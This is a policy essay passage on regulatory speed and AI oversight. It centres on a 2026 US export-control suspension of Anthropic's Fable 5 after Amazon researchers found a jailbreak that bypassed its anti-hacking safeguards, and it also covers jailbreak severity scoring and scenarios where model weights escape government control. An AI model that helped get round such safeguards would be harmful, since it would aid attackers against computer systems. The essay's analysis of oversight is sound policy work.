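Steady funding may cost less than it used to because AI does more of the work. At the alignment study's cost of $4 an hour per agent, a $100,000 grant would buy 25,000 hours of agent time, though the researcher would also need a salary. Paying for each finding may attract worthless reports. The curl project received hundreds of them even though it paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities, because sending a report took almost no effort. A grant for a year's work would give researchers less reason to send large numbers of reports, but the agency would have to accept that some researchers will find nothing.

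## Whether faster analysis leads to faster decisions

AI analysis and reports from outsiders can help an agency learn about a problem sooner, but someone in government still has to act in time. Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the pacing problem. He argues that the gap is growing because technology is speeding up while legislatures are deadlocked and agencies and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none.

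The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers added such rules before passing the Act. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. AI labor might have sped up the drafting, but most of that time went to political negotiation and to the period the Act gave firms to prepare.

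### Seven stages of delay

Regulators also need time to apply rules that already exist. A case against a developer can go through seven stages, and AI labor shortens some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What mostly sets its length | What AI labor can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Whether anyone is looking in the right place | A lot, if the agency already has the records |
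| Obtaining information | Legal deadlines and the developer's cooperation | Little except drafting the request |
| Analyzing it | Skilled hours and computing power | Most of the routine work |
| Deciding | Officials' priorities and political disputes | Little except preparing the options |
| Hearing the firm | The firm's legal right to reply | Reading the reply, but not the time allowed for it |
| Enforcing | How fast the firm can change its product | Checking whether the change works |
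| Surviving an appeal | The court's calendar | Preparing the agency's case |

The Commission's case against Google for favoring its own shopping service in search results shows how long these stages can take.

| Part of the case | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation before formal charges | 30 November 2010 to 15 April 2015 | 1,597 |
| Hearing Google and reaching a decision | 15 April 2015 to 27 June 2017 | 804 |
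| Two rounds of appeal | 27 June 2017 to 10 September 2024 | 2,632 |

If the first part of the case had been all analysis, and analysis took no time, the case would have been 1,597 days, or about a third, shorter. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because the Commission spent part of those years on failed settlement talks, though it also did some analysis after 2015. Google had to comply during the appeals, since an appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision.

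### Eighteen days of export controls

The American government acted much faster against Anthropic in 2026. On 9 June the company released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, went to the public. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

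The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and the Commerce Department then banned it from giving foreign nationals access to them without a license. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within five hours of receiving the order.

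| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the order and the models go offline | 0 |
| 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff have arrived in Washington | 2 |
| 16 June | Talks end without an agreement | 4 |
| 26 June | The department lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | 18 |
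| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 19 |

Even if analysis after Jassy's call had taken no time, the order could have come only about a day sooner. How much sooner the government could have lifted the controls is less clear, because neither side has published a breakdown of the 18 days. Anthropic had compared Fable with other models by the evening of the order. Instant analysis would have saved three days if the talks from 14 to 16 June were all analysis, or 14 days if everything before the partial approval on 26 June was.

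The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Anthropic also used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and to negotiate with the government. Fortune (2026), reporting the partial approval, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick crediting "significant progress" in the company's work with officials. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

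### What the order rested on

Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that Lutnick's order did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. The bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk.

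Anthropic then tested whether Fable had given Amazon's researchers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is easy to check. With Amazon's report and a few AI agents, the government could probably have repeated the comparison before issuing the order. The order could hardly have come sooner, but the check might have led officials to choose a milder one, such as a one-week deadline to fix the bypass.

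However, officials had concerns that such a test would not have settled. They insisted that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities, and one told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official believed the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

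That trust was already low. Some weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite The Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

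CAISI had little influence on any of this, though it seems to have tested the model beforehand. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. But it was Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played only a marginal part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government had some expert analysis, but the officials who made the decisions seem to have given it little weight.

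### Moving the testing center closer to power

CAISI had already lost some of its independence before the dispute over Fable. In April the White House asked its new director, Collin Burns, to resign within days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent head since, and the director of its parent institute now runs both.

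Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, gave the June instruction to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security. Some of their colleagues objected that the executive order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memo on national security that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

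In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

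Some critics worry that the White House could politicize the center's work, or change or suppress findings to please the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that justifies secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to President Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

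The administration's reason is plausible, because White House and Treasury officials drove the Fable decision and testers who worked beside them might have had more influence on it. But if the testers report only in private, outsiders can't tell whether officials followed their advice. The public already has this problem with Fable. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so this account comes from the company it tested. The center could publish a short summary after each decision without delaying the decision.

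OpenAI has called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, which suggests that developers respect its testing. They may also prefer technical staff to security officials who might delay their models.

### Standing supervisors

In many countries, supervisors monitor banks continuously. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) proposes the same for AI companies. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings without first opening an investigation. They could also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or, in extreme cases, revoking a license.

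Supervision would shorten the stages before a decision, because officials would already have much of the information they need. They could also raise a small problem with a company at once instead of waiting until it justified a formal case. Wills thinks this flexibility suits a field where many of the most serious risks are still speculative, because supervisors can learn about the technology before the government writes detailed rules.

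The same discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know how to comply. Wills also warns that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially if it can offer them much higher salaries. They may also use their powers too zealously, expand their work into less serious matters, or attract hackers who want the companies' secrets. He thinks good design and hiring can keep these dangers manageable. Hiring staff from several backgrounds and regularly rotating them among the companies they supervise could help, but this would be difficult for an agency that already has trouble hiring specialists.

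The dispute over Fable also shows that access to information is not enough. Anthropic says it worked with the American government, Britain's AISI and private testers for thousands of hours before the release, attacking the safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew about the planned release and did not object. Supervision works best if the people who have studied a model can also decide what to do about it, or at least must give their view before someone else decides.

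### Automatic triggers

A government could instead decide in advance which findings require action. A safety trigger would start a response when a model becomes dangerous, unlike O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger, which would bring a rule into effect when compliance becomes cheap. Officials would debate the threshold before the emergency, so AI analysis could lead to action almost immediately.

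Anthropic is drafting something that could serve this purpose, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it makes possible
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it.

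Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work. But Moussouris found it easy to carry out, so it might score high on the third. The way the scale combined these scores would determine whether the finding triggered a suspension. The companies drafting the scale have a reason to set the threshold high, so a regulator should choose the weights itself and test them on past cases.

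False alarms would also be a problem. If a government received 1,000 reports of harmless jailbreaks a year and its trigger wrongly fired on 1 percent of them, it would order ten needless suspensions. If each lasted 18 days, users would lose a total of 180 days of access across the suspended models. A person could check each alarm within a few hours, which would prevent many mistakes and still be far quicker than an ordinary proceeding. Developers might also learn to score just below the threshold without making their models much safer.

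### Orders that expire

Temporary orders let a government act before it has finished its analysis. American federal courts can issue a restraining order without first hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. The order against Anthropic applied "until further notice," so the government had no deadline to justify it or let it lapse.

A temporary order on an AI model could expire after a week unless the agency gave its evidence in writing and heard the developer's reply. AI labor would be particularly useful here because it could help the agency rerun the disputed tests within that week. A government that analyzes evidence slowly has to either suspend models for longer or act on weak evidence.

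Officials could still misuse temporary orders by renewing them repeatedly or by lifting them only if a company accepts unrelated conditions. Anthropic's promises covered future models as well as Fable, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls. Some of these promises may be good policy, such as letting government testers try models and safeguards before release. But Anthropic made them while its best models were offline, and other developers did not have to follow the same rules. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing regime.

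### When it becomes too late to act

Governments may also lose the ability to restrain AI while they are still deciding whether to do so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) imagines an international agreement that bans training above a limit on computing power and puts most AI chips in monitored data centers. He lists, in four groups, 15 developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible.

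| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Governments lose track of AI chips | Smugglers move chips to hidden data centers |
| Limits on training stop working | Better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips |
| Someone creates a dangerous model | Its weights spread beyond the developer |
| Restraint becomes politically difficult | The economy comes to depend on AI |

Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five include creating a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, which an ordinary portable drive can hold. Even if a company deleted a model, it might not be able to prove to other countries that no copies remained.

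Better training methods could also make the limits useless. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from 3 to 60 times a year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 after a little over six years at the lowest rate, or after about 20 months at the highest. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so it is unclear how much time governments would have.

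Barnett therefore advises governments to prepare before they can see a clear point of no return. He recommends five measures that would not stop AI development now: tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor how data centers use chips, requiring developers to report their models' abilities, and starting talks between the United States and China.

The Fable suspension supports his argument that control over weights matters. The government could shut the model down with a letter to Anthropic because the public reached the model through services that the company could switch off. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, the letter would have been nearly useless, however good the analysis behind it.

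Other parts of Barnett's argument are weaker. If nobody knows where a point of no return lies, it may be decades away, or governments may already have passed it, so uncertainty alone does not show how soon they should act. His argument also depends on acting early having only small downsides. He asserts this without estimating them, and some could be large. For example, he suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power instead. This would make chips easier to track but could give a few cloud companies more power over everyone else.

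Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad. It includes a model that someone could modify to help build another model that could cause a catastrophe. Some existing models might already qualify, in which case part of the window has closed. He acknowledges that much of the monitoring he proposes would be less useful to governments that accept lower assurance of safety, such as those that rely on legal liability or company reports. Even if these governments could no longer enforce a global limit on training, they might still be able to regulate AI in other ways.

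AI labor could help with some of Barnett's recommendations, such as comparing chip sales with data center records or tracking many models' test results. But he points out that researchers do not know how to translate benchmark scores into levels of risk. Until experts have a better way to interpret those scores, governments could not determine when to act just by analyzing them faster.

### What slow procedure protects

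Slow procedure gives people time to find mistakes. Public comment on a proposed rule, for example, lets companies and researchers challenge an agency's facts. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts this with the order against Anthropic, where the government was using enforcement, without public comment, to settle how export law applies to a service like Fable. Export law deals most easily with a particular item that passes from one party to another, but people could use Fable from anywhere at any time. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become a general rule before anyone has deliberately defined one.

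The facts were also uncertain. Reports gave different reasons for the order. One, citing a single source, said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and reached a settlement, so no court had to rule on the order before Fable returned. A public proceeding would have let the company answer the claims, though officials might have had to keep some intelligence secret.

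Waiting can be dangerous too. Suppose a suspension costs society c for each day it lasts, and a dangerous model would do h of damage for each day it stayed available. If officials think the probability that the model is dangerous is p, suspending it while they investigate is worthwhile when

p × h > c

If the model could do 100 times as much damage as a suspension would, officials should suspend it when p is above 1 percent. Officials who accepted that reasoning could have suspended Fable on evidence far too weak for a permanent ban. But they would have had to estimate p and h honestly, and Anthropic's comparison with other models was a good reason to lower both.

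If the model turns out to be safe, each day of the investigation has cost c. Cutting the investigation from 18 days to three would reduce the total cost by five-sixths, provided officials lifted the suspension as soon as they had the results.

The formula leaves out how a shutdown affects people's willingness to report problems. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and after Amazon's finding led to the shutdown, some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell the government if it expects a shutdown within a day. Regulators would then notice the flaw later, and faster analysis would not make up for the lost time.
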